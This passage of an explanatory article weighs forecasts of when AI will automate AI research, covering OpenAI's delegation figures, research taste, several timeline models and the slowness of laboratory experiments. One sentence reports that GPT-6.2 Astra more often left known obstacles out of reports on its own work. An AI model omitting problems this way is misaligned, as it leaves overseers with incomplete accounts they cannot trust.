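If the odds of success on the longer tasks keep growing at that rate, agents would complete 90% of them by early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date. This is a rough extrapolation, and it covers only tasks of a day or less that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

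Agents' success varied widely by type of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. For building training and evaluation environments, the figure was 29%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that models would need at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours to build good environments mostly on their own. He expected them to reach this in about three years, or around 2028.

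OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

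This is a small sign of progress in creativity, based on a few people's recollections of two models. Some of the staff said agents still lack research taste. One researcher believed people were better at generating ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses. This seems to contradict TasteVal, but the settings are very different. A TasteVal task has a fixed goal and a reliable score, while a researcher at OpenAI often has to decide what to measure. Even on TasteVal, models seemed to do worse when the score was hidden.

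An eye for discrepancies also may not automatically improve with other abilities. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model to reach the "High" level on its scale of AI self-improvement. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of OpenAI's safety documentation, that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

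Anthropic's figures rose faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure covers all research and development, so it doesn't measure how often Claude chose a problem that people would have missed.

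### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting different events. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A company could reach that point while people still made every important research decision.

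METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a simpler forecast in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out taste as a separate factor. It treats research as a collection of tasks that can't replace one another, and people concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do:

human labour per remaining task = total human labour / (1 − share automated)

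When AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. If choosing problems is in the last 1%, people will still be doing it in 2032, and it will limit how fast the rest of the work can go.

Sceptics doubt the speed-up is large even now. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures show a clear rise, but its own staff selected the work, so the figures don't settle the question. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has estimated that artificial general intelligence is about a decade away. He pointed to several abilities that models lack, including learning after training. Kokotajlo also considers this a plausible obstacle, along with the amount of data that models need, but he isn't sure that automating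 AI research requires solving either.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could have excellent scientific taste long before it met that standard. The institute also believes, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

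| Forecast or target | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn's substitution | Superintelligence | Late 2028 |
| METR's simple model | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Karpathy | Artificial general intelligence | About a decade away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

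None of these dates is a forecast for strategic taste or creativity. Some also don't account for decisions that could delay progress. Since August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It may go slower, since even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

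### When each test takes weeks

Nearly all of these estimates concern AI research, where most experiments run on a computer. The laboratory sciences will probably take longer, because a model needs the result of one experiment to choose the next well. A training program can collect many attempts at once, but it has to wait for them to finish before it can update the model.

The table assumes that each project has 30 tests in a row and that training takes 100 rounds, the number of steps in EvoEnv's training. It also assumes unlimited equipment, so that every project in a round can run at the same time.

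| Time for one test | One project | 100 rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, such as checking a formal proof | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1 hour, such as a small machine learning experiment | 30 hours | 4 months |
| 2 weeks, such as an experiment on growing cells | 14 months | 115 years |

Building more laboratories would not avoid the 115 years, because the waits come one after another. Developers would have to train models in some other way, for example on simulations, records of past experiments or quick experiments in another field, and hope that the judgement carried over. Zitnik and her co-authors expect that AI scientists in biomedicine will have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. They describe how this could work, with AI reviewing hypotheses as results come in but human scientists choosing the experiments.

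Human scientists face the same delays and still acquire good judgement within a career. A model that learned as much from each experiment as a good doctoral student does wouldn't need 100 rounds of training. Current models need far more practice than people do, so progress in learning from fewer examples could bring the date forward more in biology than in computing.

In mathematics, the wait is shorter for only some kinds of judgement. Models can practise proving theorems quickly, but mathematicians may take decades to decide whether a theorem was worth proving.

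AI research has slow experiments too, since developers can't be sure that an idea works at full scale until they have trained a large model with it. Having more automated researchers can speed up the proposal of experiments, but they would still have to wait for the results. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* similarly concludes that limits on running work in parallel could delay an explosion in capabilities even after AI has automated the research.

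Slow tests also make taste more valuable. Suppose a biology project takes 60 weeks, with 10 weeks of planning and analysis and 50 weeks of waiting for 25 experiments. An AI system that did all the planning and analysis instantly would shorten it to 50 weeks. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only 12, the project would take 24 weeks. Most of the time saved would come from experimental taste, which a model can't easily practise in a field where every experiment takes two weeks.
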